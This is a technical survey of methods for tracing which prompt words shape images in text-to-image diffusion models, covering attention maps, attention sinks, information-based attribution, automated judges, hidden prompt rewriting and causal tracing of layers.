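
The DAAM paper tests its maps on 200 generated images. Half came from real captions in COCO, a large collection of described photographs, and half from captions with the nouns swapped at random, to get scenes that the model had probably never seen. The objects named by countable nouns were then outlined by hand. With $\tau=0.4$, the average overlap between mask and outline was 60.7% for the real captions and 58.3% for the scrambled ones. Marking the whole image would have scored about 20%. CLIPSeg, a network trained to find regions from text, scored 71.6% and 70.9%. DAAM's scores are good for a method with no such training.

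Comparing maps with outlines only works for words that describe something with edges. To cover other words too, the researchers sampled 200 words from each of 14 parts of speech and had three people rate each of the 2,800 maps from "bad" to "excellent". They dropped a word–image pair if any rater called the word too abstract, which left six parts of speech with enough ratings. Nouns, proper nouns, verbs and adjectives scored about "good", and numerals and adverbs were closer to "fair".

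The raters saw the picture, the map and the prompt with the word in red, so they were judging whether the map made sense to them. *What the DAAM* calls this a demonstration of plausibility, which fits Jacovi and Goldberg's use of the term. Its conclusion also claims to have proved the method correct, which neither test can do.

The overlap scores also depend on analysis choices, such as which layers supply the maps. In *Open-Vocabulary Attention Maps with Token Optimization for Semantic Segmentation in Diffusion Models*, Marcos-Manchón, Alcover-Couso and colleagues (2024) compared layers of Stable Diffusion 1.5 on 600 images of single objects. Overlap was 71.5% for maps from the coarsest layers alone, 40.2% for maps from the finest layers, and 70.4% for maps from all layers. Using only the finest layers would therefore give a very different picture of which image region is linked to a word.

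### Adjectives that spread and nouns that compete

In 1,000 COCO prompts, the maps of adjectives tended to spread beyond their nouns, although one would expect "blue" in "a blue car" to highlight only the car. On average, the adjective's map covered 77.6% of the noun's, but the noun's map covered only 62.4% of the adjective's.

The DAAM study then tested the prompt "a rusty shovel sitting in a clean shed". The map for "rusty" covered much of the picture, and the shed did not look clean. The researchers then held all the attention maps fixed, which keeps the layout in place, and changed the adjective to "metallic" or "wooden". The shed turned grey or wooden along with the shovel. Adjectives similarly affected the surroundings in images of a bumpy ball on a hill and a blue car in a street.

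This intervention, though only on a handful of examples, shows that the adjective affects the background, but not that the adjective's wide map is the reason. CLIP processes text from left to right, so the vector for "shed" may already contain information about "rusty". That vector could then carry the new adjective's effect into the background even if no position there attended to the adjective itself.

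Maps also overlap more when two nouns are of the same kind. For prompts like "a giraffe and a zebra", the maps overlapped by 46.7%, compared with 22.9% for unrelated nouns, and both objects appeared in 52% of images rather than 61%. Both objects appeared in at most 36% of images with highly overlapping maps and in more than 70% of images with little overlap.

Early attention maps can warn that an image will turn out badly. Cui, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Probe*, trained a small network to predict the quality of the finished image from attention maps in the first few steps. Its predictions had a correlation of more than 0.7 with the actual scores, in models that included SDXL, FLUX.1 and Qwen-Image. When early attention to a word was scattered, the object was often missing or badly drawn. But the scattered attention may not have caused the failure, because an unlucky seed could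 produce both.

### Choosing among attention heads

DAAM gives every head the same weight, although heads respond to different things. Park, Ko and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Attention Head Position Patterns Can Align with Human Visual Concepts*, ranked the heads of Stable Diffusion 1.4 by their relevance to 34 visual concepts, such as animals, materials and colours. They had GPT-4o supply ten words for each concept. Then, while the model generated an unrelated image, they did the following for each head at each step:

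1. Pick one word at random for each concept.
2. Compute how strongly the image positions in this head would attend to each of the 34 words, and average over positions.
3. Give one point to the concept with the highest average.

Each head produced 105,000 points over 2,100 images of 50 steps each. A concept's "head relevance vector" lists the points it received from each of the 128 heads, scaled to a fixed total.

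To test these vectors, Park and colleagues multiplied the attention maps of the prompt's words by −2, one head at a time. In one example, an object lost its copper look after they changed the 11 heads most relevant to materials. When they started with the least relevant heads, the copper remained visible until they had changed 71. In SDXL, which has about 1,300 such heads, a sofa disappeared after 211 heads when they started with the most relevant, and after 711 when they started with the least relevant. Similarity scores for several other concepts followed the same pattern.

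This is good evidence that heads specialise, but the factor of −2 subtracts twice what the word would have added. The copper may have disappeared because the altered heads steered the image away from copper, rather than because the image needed those heads to show it.

The ranking can also be used to reduce misreadings of ambiguous words. For ten prompts containing such words, such as "lavender" meant as a colour, Park and colleagues strengthened the heads for the intended concept and weakened those for the unwanted one. According to human judges, the misreading rate fell from 63.0% to 15.9%.

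The same group later used the ranking to improve heat maps. In *Selective Aggregation of Attention Maps Improves Diffusion-Based Visual Interpretation*, Park, Ko and colleagues (2026) averaged the attention maps of only the 30 heads most relevant to animals. On 100 generated pictures of animals, the resulting heat maps had a 77.7% overlap with automatically drawn outlines, compared with 75.4% for DAAM. Maps from the 30 least relevant heads reached 61.7% at the same threshold.

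The gain over DAAM is small and depends on the number of heads. At that threshold, 40 heads gave 74.1% and 20 gave 70.0%, both worse than DAAM, and the researchers chose 30 using the same animal benchmark. Head selection looks more useful for diagnosis. Given "A mouse and other office objects are on the desk", Stable Diffusion drew both an animal and a computer mouse. DAAM's map for "mouse" covered both, while the animal heads highlighted only the animal and the electronics heads highlighted only the device.

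### Maps for words that are not in the prompt

A user may want to ask about something that the prompt never mentioned, such as the monkey's mouth in a picture made from "monkey with hat walking". Marcos-Manchón and colleagues do this with a second prompt $y'$ that the generator never receives. They store the image queries $Q_{i,t}$ from the original run, at layer $i$ and step $t$, and combine them with keys from the second prompt:

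$$A=\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{Q_{i,t}\,K_i'^{\,T}}{\sqrt d}\right),\qquad K'_i=W_K^{(i)}\,\tau(y').$$

Adding these maps up as before gives an "open-vocabulary attention map". If the second prompt is the same as the first, the result is the ordinary DAAM map.

The generator never received the word "mouth", so the word cannot have affected the picture, yet its map still highlights the mouth. The same calculation produces the map for "monkey". A clear map for "monkey" therefore shows that the highlighted image positions match the word, but it is not, by itself, evidence that the word put a monkey in the picture.

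A second result from Marcos-Manchón and colleagues shows that mask scores can improve without any gain in understanding how the pictures were generated. They took the vector for a class name, such as "car", and adjusted it until its map fitted the object's outline in a single annotated image. With these tuned vectors, DAAM's overlap on the 600 simple images rose from 66.2% to 79.7%, although the pictures and the causes of everything in them were unchanged.

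Some researchers nevertheless read these maps as evidence of influence. *BiasMap* (Chakraborty, Che and colleagues, 2025) generated images from prompts that name a profession, then computed maps for words about gender or race that were not in the prompt. It treats a large overlap between such a word's map and the profession's map as a sign that the model has entangled the two concepts, since both words would have influenced the same pixels. But the word about gender or race did not influence the image, because it was not in the prompt. A picture of one doctor would probably give a large overlap between "woman" and "doctor" because both words describe the same person. The overlap may still be worth studying as a measure of how the model represents people, but it needs a comparison with words that carry no stereotype.

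### Concept tokens in multimodal diffusion transformers

This method doesn't carry over directly to FLUX.1 or Stable Diffusion 3, where the text vectors change from block to block along with the image. Getting the right vector for "mouth" in a late block would require sending the word through the earlier blocks, which would change the picture.

Helbling, Meral and colleagues (2025), in *ConceptAttention*, solved this with tokens that read the image without being read by it. The T5 encoder turns each concept, such as "dragon" or "sky", into a vector. In every double-stream block, the model's existing text weights turn the concept vectors into queries $q_c$, keys $k_c$ and values $v_c$. The concept tokens then attend to the image patches (marked $x$) and to one another:

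$$o_c=\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(q_c\,[k_x,k_c]^{T}\right)[v_x,v_c].$$

The image patches and prompt tokens attend only to each other, as they would without the concept tokens, so the picture doesn't change. The concept vectors go through the rest of the block like ordinary text and then enter the next block.

The heat map compares what comes out of the attention operation for each patch, $o_x$, with what comes out for each concept:

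$$\phi=\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(o_x\,o_c^{T}\right).$$

Helbling and colleagues average this map over the last ten double-stream blocks. The attention outputs are weighted sums of value vectors, so the map includes information that ordinary attention maps leave out. The map doesn't cover the 38 single-stream blocks that follow in FLUX.1.

The softmax divides each patch's weight among the listed concepts, so a concept's weight depends on which others are on the list. Suppose a patch on the sofa has products of 1 with "dog", 3 with "sofa" and 0 with "background" (invented numbers). "Dog" then gets a weight of 0.11. If the user leaves "sofa" off the list, the weight for "dog" on the same patch rises to 0.73.

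The table gives the average overlap with human outlines, in per cent, on two standard collections of photographs.

| Method | Generator | ImageNet-Segmentation | PascalVOC, one class per image | PascalVOC, several classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAAM | Stable Diffusion 2 | 47.6 | 45.0 | – |
| DAAM | SDXL | 64.6 | 56.0 | 11.0 |
| Raw attention | FLUX.1 [schnell] | 59.9 | 54.8 | 27.0 |
| ConceptAttention | FLUX.1 [schnell] | 71.0 | 76.5 | 51.4 |

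The two FLUX.1 rows are the fairest comparison because the DAAM rows also differ in the generator. ConceptAttention is clearly better in the FLUX.1 comparison, especially with several classes in one picture. It relies on the concept tokens attending to one another. Without that, its score on ImageNet-Segmentation drops from 71.0% to 62.0%. Helbling and colleagues suggest that this attention pushes the concepts apart, which would keep their maps distinct.

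These images are all photographs. Helbling and colleagues added noise to each one, ran FLUX.1 on it and looked for a class they already knew was present. If a photograph shows a dog, no prompt produced it, so the test measures how well FLUX.1 recognises a dog. Even when the picture is generated, a concept token cannot affect it. ConceptAttention is good at finding the dog, but it cannot show whether the word "dog" caused it to appear.

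### Attention without matching content

A token that receives a lot of attention may not matter much, because some tokens or positions, called attention sinks, draw heavy attention without matching content. A common explanation is that the attention weights at each image position must sum to 1, so the full weight must go to some tokens even when none are relevant.

In their study of FLUX.1, Z-Image and Infinity-2B, Li and colleagues measured the average attention that each token $j$ receives from all $N$ positions,

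$$\hat A_j=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}A_{ij},$$

and, in the two diffusion models, counted a token as a sink if it received more than ten times the mean. Text position 7 was the strongest sink in 13% of FLUX.1's heads, the last text slot in 6%, and the bottom-left corner of the image in 3%. Different prompts put different tokens in position 7, so a word might get a bright map partly because of its place in the sentence.

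Only 3–5% of heads concentrate their attention this strongly, and they are almost the same heads for short and long prompts. The targets of their attention are less stable. The main sink varied a lot between prompts in 6.8% of FLUX.1's heads for a set of short prompts and in 92.2% for a set of longer ones.

When Li and colleagues set the sinks' value vectors to zero in the 50 most concentrated heads, the average score fell by 0.71% in FLUX.1 and 0.58% in Z-Image, slightly more than when they only discouraged attention to the sinks. The score fell by 5.45% in Infinity-2B, but that model's main sink is the token for the entire canvas, which carries information. Removing the 100 most concentrated heads from Z-Image lowered the score by 5.84%. They did not compare this with removing 100 random heads, so it is hard to say how much of that loss comes from the sinks.

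They also gave FLUX.1 an extra trained token with no image content, to see whether it would absorb the surplus attention. The GenEval score rose from 67.14 to 68.85, but the new token became the main sink in only 0.53% of heads and the old sinks remained. The improvement therefore probably didn't come from moving the sinks.

Wu and Summa also masked more sinks at once in Stable Diffusion 3. Almost all the strongest sinks there were text tokens, partly because image positions outnumber text tokens and so dominate the average. Masking 10 or 50 sinks lowered a learned score of human preference by 0.005 and 0.020 more, respectively, than masking random tokens did. The CLIP score still did not clearly change, so the attention a token receives is a poor measure of how much it helps the image match the prompt.

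### The dispute over attention as explanation

Several years earlier, language researchers had debated whether attention weights explain a model's output. In *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), Jain and Wallace compared the attention weights of text models with two other measures of a word's importance: gradients, and the change in the output when they deleted the word. The weights didn't consistently agree with either. Jain and Wallace then shuffled the weights or searched for very different ones, and often found alternatives that left the output almost unchanged.

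*Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) illustrates this with the sentence "John travelled to the garden" and a question about where John went. The model gives almost the same answer after its attention has moved to an irrelevant word. *An Analysis of Attention over Clinical Notes for Predictive Tasks* (2019) applied the same tests to models that read medical records, and most predictions again stayed the same. A doctor has little reason to trust a heat map over a patient's notes if it could look completely different without changing the prediction.

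*Attention is not not Explanation* (2019) gives the best reply to the argument from alternative weights. That argument works only if an explanation has to be exclusive, so that no other set of weights could have led to the same output. This is a demanding requirement, because an outcome can have several sufficient explanations, and a model that would have given the same answer with other weights still used the ones it did. But the reply doesn't resolve the disagreement between attention weights and deletion tests, which is the more serious problem for tracing a picture to its prompt.

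Serrano and Smith (2019) came to a more moderate view in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, calling attention a noisy predictor of importance. When they altered the attention weights in trained text classifiers, higher weights often had a larger effect on the output, but there were many exceptions, and rankings based on gradients predicted the effects better.

### What happens when researchers change the attention

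In image generators, the effect of changing attention seems to depend on the token. Masking an attention sink leaves the image's match with the prompt intact, much as in the text models, but changing the attention to content words can change what the image shows.

*Towards Understanding Cross and Self-Attention in Stable Diffusion for Text-Guided Image Editing* (2024) provides some evidence that attention weights contain more than a location and that they affect the result. In tests on edits that involved words such as "rabbit" and "coral", the edits failed when the researchers replaced the word's attention map and succeeded when they left it alone. Classifiers trained to guess a word's category from its map also did well for both animals and colours. An outline might be enough to identify an animal, but it is a less obvious explanation for colours. The experiment by Park and colleagues on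 copper and other concepts supports the same conclusion, since the order in which they altered the heads made such a difference.

These experiments show that attention to words affects the image. They don't test whether a particular heat map is faithful, because they change a word's attention over the whole image. A direct test would generate a picture with "dog" in the prompt and compute the DAAM map for that word. It would then rerun the generation twice with the same seed, blocking attention to "dog" only inside the highlighted region in the first rerun and only in an equally large region elsewhere in the second. If the map is faithful, the dog should disappear or change in the first rerun and stay much the same in the second. None of the studies above did this. In a CLIP-based model, the dog might well remain in both reruns, because the end-of-text tokens can supply it too.

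## Measuring a word's effect from the model's outputs

The simplest experiment on a word is to delete it from the prompt, generate again from the same seed, and compare the two pictures. For example, "a green dog on a red sofa" can be compared with "a green dog on a sofa" to measure the effect of "red". This requires no attention maps or access to the model's layers. It also captures the word's influence on neighbouring tokens inside the text encoder, which replacing the word's vector after encoding would miss. The main difficulty is interpreting the difference between the pictures.

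### Editing the prompt at a fixed seed

The seed has to stay fixed, because a new one would rearrange the picture even if the prompt stayed the same. *Good Seed Makes a Good Crop* found that the seed acts mostly through the starting noise, and much less through the noise that some samplers add at later steps.

Even with identical starting noise, deleting one word can change the whole picture. Kong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretable Diffusion via Information Decomposition*, attribute this to the repeated denoising. A small change in the first step alters the latent that the second step receives, and the difference can grow over later steps. Guidance probably amplifies it, since at a strength of $s=5$, a shift of 0.01 in the prediction made with the prompt becomes 0.05 in the combined prediction. Deleting "red" from the prompt may therefore change which way the dog's head is turned.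 In that run the word did affect the dog's pose, but with another seed the pose might stay the same.

Averaging over seeds separates a word's regular effect from such accidents. Pixel differences are a poor thing to average, since any shift in layout makes them large. It is better to score the property in question, with $f=1$ if the sofa is red and $f=0$ if not, and to compare the pictures seed by seed:

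$$\hat\Delta_w=\frac1n\sum_{s=1}^{n}\Big[f\big(x_s(y)\big)-f\big(x_s(y\setminus w)\big)\Big].$$

Here $x_s(y)$ is the picture from prompt $y$ and seed $s$, and $y\setminus w$ is the prompt without the word $w$. Suppose the sofa is red in 18 of 20 pictures with the word and in 3 of 20 without it. The effect is $(18-3)/20=0.75$. If every seed that gave a red sofa without the word also gave one with it, the standard error is about 0.10, so the word clearly matters. But the word made no difference to the colour for the three seeds that gave a red sofa either way.

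*VisualPrompter* (2025), which presents a tool for improving prompts, repeated its evaluation with five seeds on two generators. The average scores over more than a thousand prompts barely changed, which the paper attributes to seeds affecting layout more than content. This suggests that averages over many prompts depend little on the seed. A claim about a single prompt still needs many seeds, given the gap between the best and worst seeds in *All Seeds Are Not Equal*.

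The measured effect also depends on how the prompt is edited. In a test in *DiffusionPID* (Zawar, Dewan and colleagues, 2024), deleting "desk" left the prompt "The was a sturdy table perfect for working", so part of any change in the picture could come from the broken sentence. Swapping in another word keeps the grammar intact, but it measures the original word's effect only relative to its replacement. For example, replacing "red" with "blue" in a prompt for a red sofa can have a large effect even if nearly every sofa would have been red without either word.

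### Comparing denoising errors with and without the text

Prompt edits need a rule for scoring the pictures. Kong and colleagues developed a measure that works without one and applies to a picture that already exists. It relies on the fact that a good description of an image should help the denoiser predict the noise in it. The derivation goes as follows:

1. Add known noise $\epsilon$ to an image $x$, at noise level $\alpha$, to get $x_\alpha$. The denoiser's estimate of the noise is $\hat\epsilon_\alpha(x_\alpha)$.
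2. For an ideal denoiser, the squared errors over all noise levels add up to a measure of how improbable the image is:
$$-\log p(x)=\tfrac12\int \mathbb{E}\,\|\epsilon-\hat\epsilon_\alpha(x_\alpha)\|^2\,d\alpha+\text{const}.$$
3. The same equation holds, with the same constant, when the denoiser also receives the prompt $y$. Its estimate is then $\hat\epsilon_\alpha(x_\alpha|y)$, and the left side becomes $-\log p(x|y)$.
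4. Let $m_0(\alpha)$ be the average squared error without the prompt, and $m_y(\alpha)$ the average with it. Subtracting one equation from the other removes the constant:
$$\log p(x|y)-\log p(x)=\tfrac12\int \big(m_0(\alpha)-m_y(\alpha)\big)\,d\alpha.$$

The result is the information the prompt carries about this image. It is positive if the prompt makes the image more likely and negative if it makes the image less likely. Its average over many pairs of images and prompts is the mutual information, a standard measure of how strongly two things depend on each other.

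A simpler version uses only the two predictions. Let $b$ be the error with the prompt and $d$ the difference between the predictions, so that the error without the prompt is $b+d$. Then

$$\|b+d\|^2-\|b\|^2=\|d\|^2+2\,b\cdot d.$$

For an ideal denoiser the last term averages to zero. If the remaining error still correlated with anything the denoiser could compute from its inputs, a better denoiser would exist. That leaves

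$$i(x;y)=\tfrac12\int \mathbb{E}\,\|\hat\epsilon_\alpha(x_\alpha)-\hat\epsilon_\alpha(x_\alpha|y)\|^2\,d\alpha.$$

For example, if the true noise for one number in the latent at one noise level is 0.8, and the model predicts 0.2 without the prompt and 0.6 with it, the squared errors are 0.36 and 0.04. The prompt therefore reduces the squared error by 0.32, while the squared difference between the predictions is 0.16. These two measures agree only on average, but the squared difference is never negative and fluctuates less, so Kong and colleagues generally prefer it. Classifier-free guidance amplifies the same difference between predictions.

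The squared difference between the denoiser's two outputs is a sum over image positions, so a heat map can show how much each position contributes. To isolate one word, the denoiser runs once with the full prompt and once with that word removed. This conditional version measures, for example, what "red" adds to a prompt that already mentions a green dog on a sofa.

Kong and colleagues tested the measure on Stable Diffusion 2.1 with photographs from COCO. They ran the generation process backwards, from each photograph to its noise, and then forwards again with one word deleted or swapped. When they left the prompt unchanged, this process almost always restored the photograph. A word's conditional information predicted the overall change in the image much better than attention did. For a picture of a woman in a hospital, deleting "bed" had no effect, and the word's conditional information was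 low because the rest of the prompt already implied a bed.

The measure is less useful for predicting where the change will happen. It did about as well as attention when the change stayed local, and both did badly when one word altered the whole picture. The correlation between the information map and the actual change was 0.73 in one image and 0.25 in another. A low value is therefore decent evidence that deleting the word will do little, but a high value doesn't reliably predict which pixels will change.

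Context matters most for abstract words, such as adjectives and verbs. The correlation between a word's information measured with and without the rest of the prompt was 0.89 for nouns but only 0.17 for abstract words. When measured with the rest of the prompt, the information from abstract words was mostly near zero because the context already supplied most of what they contributed.

Conditional information outlined objects slightly less accurately than DAAM, with an overlap of 32–34% compared with about 35%. Combining the two gave 42–43%. Conditional information's low score is not a serious flaw, because its map tends to highlight informative details, such as an elephant's eyes and tusks, rather than the whole animal.

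The method assumes an ideal denoiser, which a trained network is not, so the estimates can be too high or too low. It also requires noise predictions for a chosen image at chosen noise levels, though not access to the model's layers. Kong and colleagues suggest that the method may help with models behind commercial interfaces, but a service that returns only finished pictures does not provide those predictions.

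### Splitting the information between two words

Measuring one word at a time misses what words do together. In "he swung a baseball bat", the word "baseball" may seem superfluous to a person, but it could be what makes the generator draw sports equipment and not an animal. DiffusionPID, the method of Zawar and colleagues, splits the information that two words jointly carry about an image into four parts:

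$$i(y_1,y_2;x)=r+u_1+u_2+s.$$

The redundancy $r$ is what both words provide, $u_1$ and $u_2$ are what only one of them provides, and the synergy $s$ comes only from the combination. Let $i_k$ be the information that word $k$ carries by itself, calculated as above, and $h_k=-\log p(y_k)$ its surprisal, which is higher for less expected words. Zawar and colleagues take the surprisal from BERT, a language model. Then

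$$r=\min_k h_k-\min_k\,(h_k-i_k),\qquad u_k=i_k-r,$$

and the synergy is whatever remains of the joint information.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that "bat" has a surprisal of 7 and carries 2 units of information about the picture, "baseball" has a surprisal of 8 and carries 3, and together they carry 6. The redundancy is $7-\min(5,5)=2$, so "bat" contributes no unique information and "baseball" contributes 1 unit. The remaining 3 units, half the total, are synergy, which comes from the combination of the two words.

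This split depends partly on BERT. If the two surprisals are swapped, the redundancy rises to 3, the unique contribution of "bat" falls to −1 and the synergy rises to 4, even though the picture and the generator are unchanged.

In the baseball picture that Stable Diffusion 2.1 generated, "bat" had high synergy with "baseball" and lower synergy with "He" and "swung". The prompt was one of 242 containing words with several meanings. When the generator drew the animal for "mole" in a prompt about a coworker, the synergy between "mole" and "coworker" was low. Redundancy was high in pictures where the generator merged two objects, such as a cat and an elephant.

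Zawar and colleagues also used redundancy to find words they could delete. In a picture of a laptop and a mouse, redundancy was high around the mouse. Deleting "mouse" changed the picture little, while deleting "laptop" changed it drastically. The conditional information for "mouse" was high, so someone relying on it alone would have wrongly expected a large change.

The evidence for DiffusionPID is mainly example pictures, all generated with seed 42, and the paper doesn't report how often high redundancy predicted a harmless deletion. The deletion test also begins by adding noise to the finished image, which may help the edited version stay similar to it.

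The tests for social bias cover more cases. Zawar and colleagues compared the redundancy of 188 job titles with "male" and "female", on a scale from 0 to 1. "Doctor" scored 0.871 with "male" and 0.090 with "female", while "babysitter" scored 0.240 and 0.531. They conclude that the model has learned gender stereotypes. The scores suggest that the words overlap, but every prompt specified a gender, so the scores don't show how often the model draws a male doctor when the prompt doesn't specify one. Generating images from the prompt "a doctor" with many seeds would test this more directly.

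### Checking for content with questions

In large experiments, researchers use a vision-language model to judge whether each sofa is red. TIFA breaks a prompt into questions with expected answers and compares those with the model's answers about the picture. For the green dog, the questions might be whether there is a dog, whether it is green and whether it is on a sofa. DSG makes some questions depend on others, so that a picture without a dog should not get credit for the dog's colour. VQAScore puts the whole prompt into one question and uses the probability of "yes" as the score. *DesignTaste* (2026) reviews all three as standard tests of whether a picture contains the requested content.

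Detailed questions have a weakness that Ramos, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *DEPICT*, identified and tried to fix. DSG and Soft-TIFA, a version of TIFA that uses answer probabilities, expect "yes" to every question. This fails for "a sofa without a dog". DEPICT therefore puts each question to the vision-language model twice, once with the picture and once with only the prompt, and rewards agreement:

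$$a=p_{\text{text}}\,p_{\text{image}}+\bar p_{\text{text}}\,\bar p_{\text{image}},$$

where $p$ is the probability of "yes" and $\bar p$ the probability of "no". Suppose the question is whether there is a dog, and the probability of "yes" is 0.02 from the prompt and 0.05 from a correct picture. If the other answer is always "no", the agreement is $0.02\times0.05+0.98\times0.95\approx0.93$. Soft-TIFA would give the same picture 0.05. DEPICT averages the agreement over the questions, giving more weight to those that the prompt clearly settles, and combines the result with a VQAScore-style question about the whole prompt.

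The table shows the rank correlation between each method's scores and human ratings on three collections, where 1 is a perfect match. The last column gives the accuracy on a multiple-choice test with negated descriptions. All four methods used the same vision-language model, Qwen3.5-27B.

| Method | GenAI-Bench | TIFA160 | RichHF-18K | Negation, % correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSG | 0.549 | 0.673 | 0.594 | 34.7 |
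| Soft-TIFA | 0.546 | 0.762 | 0.636 | 19.1 |
| VQAScore | 0.698 | 0.737 | 0.656 | 84.7 |
| DEPICT | 0.720 | 0.780 | 0.667 | 86.9 |

DEPICT's lead in human agreement is clear only on GenAI-Bench, because the 95% intervals for its lead on the other two collections include zero. The choice of vision-language model matters at least as much. Switching VQAScore to a newer model, Qwen3-VL-4B, raised its correlation on GenAI-Bench from 0.553 to 0.628.

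CLIP score did far worse, with correlations of 0.168, 0.300 and 0.057 on the same collections. An unchanged CLIP score is therefore weak evidence that the details of a picture stayed the same, and many experiments on padding and attention sinks rely on CLIP scores.

Agreement also depends on the kind of question. *Blending Concepts* (2026) compared automatic judges with five trained annotators on 200 pictures of visual metaphors. Accuracy was above 83% for questions about the subject and meaning, and lower for questions about how the picture combined its elements. Long prompts are even harder to judge. *TIT-Score* (2025) reports that its embedding-based method matched human preferences with 66.38% accuracy, while CLIP score was not reliably better than chance.

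Even a perfect judge could only establish that the sofa is red, not that the word "red" made it so. To measure the word's effect, the judge has to answer the same question about pictures generated with and without the word. Its answers then serve as $f$ in the average over seeds. This method still misses effects that no question covers, such as the unrequested window behind the sofa, which a list of questions drawn from the prompt would never mention.

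### Prompts that the user never sees

In commercial systems, a language model often revises the user's prompt or plans the image before generation. Deleting a word from the user's prompt then measures its effect through both the language model and the image model, so the word may matter only because it changed the rewrite.

OpenAI states that its image generation tool automatically revises the prompt and returns the new text in a field called "revised_prompt". In its documentation's example, the user requests a "gray tabby cat hugging an otter with an orange scarf". In the revised prompt, the otter wears the scarf, and both animals are "cute and friendly", in a "warm, heartwarming style". The user didn't specify which animal wore the scarf or mention a style, so anyone tracing the picture's mood should begin with the revised prompt. The field is optional in the reference for OpenAI's separate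 image interface, *Images*. The image generation tool's listed settings include size, quality and background, but no seed.

Google's current image models use a reasoning process that developers cannot switch off, according to Google's *Nano Banana image generation*. This process can produce up to two interim images before the final one. Developers can view these images and a summary of the reasoning, but the summary is weaker evidence than the exact text that guided the generator. The models can also use Google Search, so some of a picture's content may come from a web page. The basic code examples in the guide do not set a seed.

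Google's older Imagen models, which it has shut down, had a prompt rewriter that was on by default. According to Google Cloud's *Use prompt rewriter*, the service returned the rewritten prompt only if the original had fewer than 30 words. Users who wrote longer prompts could turn the rewriter off, but they could not see the rewritten prompt.

Several other services give users control over the seed:

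- Midjourney accepts any whole number from 0 to 4,294,967,295 and recommends fixing it when testing changes to a prompt. Midjourney's *Seeds* describes results in version 8.1 as "99% identical", so a very small difference between two pictures may not come from the prompt.
- Adobe's Firefly interface accepts seeds and reports the seed of every generated image, according to Adobe's *Terminology*.
- FLUX.2 [pro] accepts a seed on Cloudflare's hosting service, as an example in Cloudflare's *FLUX.2 [pro] Preview* shows. For FLUX.2 [flex], Cloudflare also documents a way to turn off prompt expansion, so that the generator receives the literal prompt.
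- Ideogram has settings for both the seed and its rewriter, Magic Prompt, but Ideogram's *Image Settings* warns that the available settings depend on the model.

Venice, another hosting service, returns the rewritten prompt in a response header and omits that header if the prompt was not rewritten. A developer tracing an image back to its prompt can therefore tell whether the generator received the original or the rewritten prompt.

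The lack of a seed setting mainly prevents us from knowing what a particular picture would have looked like without a given word. We can still estimate the word's average effect. In the red sofa example, two independent sets of 20 pictures would still give an effect of 0.75 for "red", with a standard error of 0.104 instead of 0.097.

A hidden rewrite is a bigger obstacle because, to separate the rewriter's effect from the generator's, a researcher would have to edit the rewritten prompt and send it to the generator without a second rewrite. The researcher would need to be able to see the rewrite and turn the rewriter off.

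### Recovering the prompt from the picture

If the prompt is missing, one might try to recover it from the image. *PROVE* (2026) describes this task, prompt inversion, as finding a text from which the generator reproduces the target image. The text doesn't have to be the original prompt. Researchers usually evaluate it by measuring how similar the two images or the two texts are, or by asking people how readable it is. A recovered prompt can therefore score well on image similarity even if it is missing many of the user's words.

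The criteria in *Towards Effective Prompt Stealing Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) are similar. A stolen prompt succeeds if it reproduces the picture's appearance and still gives a similar look when the subject changes. That is suitable for copying a style, but it doesn't establish which words produced the original. Finding the exact prompt by brute force is infeasible, since a 40-word prompt from a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has $50{,}000^{40}$ possibilities, or about $10^{188}$.

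Practical methods therefore narrow the search, and *PROMPTMINER* (2025) compares several of them. PEZ and PH2P use gradients to adjust a candidate prompt, and the paper lists neither as suitable for a closed model. Other methods need only the image. BLIP writes an ordinary caption, and CLIP Interrogator combines BLIP with CLIP to suggest a prompt that includes style terms. PromptStealer uses two trained models, one for the subject and one for the style.

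Better search cannot remove the ambiguity. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a prompt given an image is

$$p(y|x)\propto p(x|y)\,p(y).$$

If two prompts make the image equally likely, the image provides no evidence for choosing between them, so the only basis for choosing is a guess about what people tend to write, $p(y)$. For example, the prompts with and without "bed" led to the same hospital picture. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Prompt Template Stealing for Text-to-Image Models* (2025) points out that randomness adds to the problem. A red sofa could come from the word "red" or from the random seed.

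If a rewriter changes the user's prompt before it reaches the image model, even perfect prompt recovery would produce only the rewritten text. For OpenAI's picture of the cat and the otter, the recovered prompt would include the "heartwarming style" that the user never asked for.

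## Finding the layers that produce a concept

To find where in a model the word "red" turns a sofa red, researchers change values inside the network and see how the image changes. Deleting the word from the prompt can show that it had this effect, but not where. Some researchers damage the prompt and then restore one layer's original values, some replace the text that a layer reads, and some remove weights. These experiments often identify different places in the same model.

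### Causal tracing

Causal tracing comes from research on language models, where it pointed to a few middle layers as the place where a model stores facts. Basu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, adapted it to Stable Diffusion. For a prompt such as "a house in the style of Van Gogh", the procedure is:

1. Generate the image normally and record the output of every layer at every denoising step.
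2. Add random noise to the input vectors for "Van Gogh" and generate again. The style disappears.
3. Repeat the damaged run, but overwrite one layer's output with the recorded values at every step.
4. Measure the CLIP score between the new image and the original prompt. If the score is high enough, the layer counts as causal.
5. Do the same for every other layer.

Basu and colleagues set the threshold using people's yes-or-no judgements on ten prompts per attribute, then ran the test on more than 1,200 prompts about objects, styles, colours and actions.

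In the text encoder, only repairing the first self-attention layer at the last token of the subject ("Gogh") brought the concept back. This could be because the first layer is the last point at which a single repair still reaches everything, and not because that layer stores the model's knowledge of Van Gogh. CLIP passes a word's meaning on to later tokens, so a repair in a later layer may come after the damaged vector has already affected those tokens.

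The causal layers in the U-Net were scattered, though most were in the second half, and they differed between attributes. Restoring the first self-attention layer brought back a style but not an object, colour or action. Most cross-attention layers had little effect, even though they are where the text enters the U-Net.

The U-Net results are hard to interpret because the recorded values include the half-formed picture. Restoring a layer could bring back the style merely because the picture passes through that layer. In an additional test that supports this reading, Basu and colleagues added noise to the entire encoded prompt, and restoring certain layers still brought the image close to the original. Those layers evidently held content that the model had already taken from the text in the normal run.

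### Giving a few layers a different prompt

Causal tracing did not carry over well to other models. *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (Basu, Rezaei and colleagues, 2024) found the same decisive text-encoder layer in Stable Diffusion 2.1, but no such layer in SDXL or DeepFloyd IF. In the denoiser, only about 5% of SDXL's layers were causal, and DeepFloyd had no strongly causal layer. The single decisive layer seems to occur only in models that use one CLIP encoder by itself.

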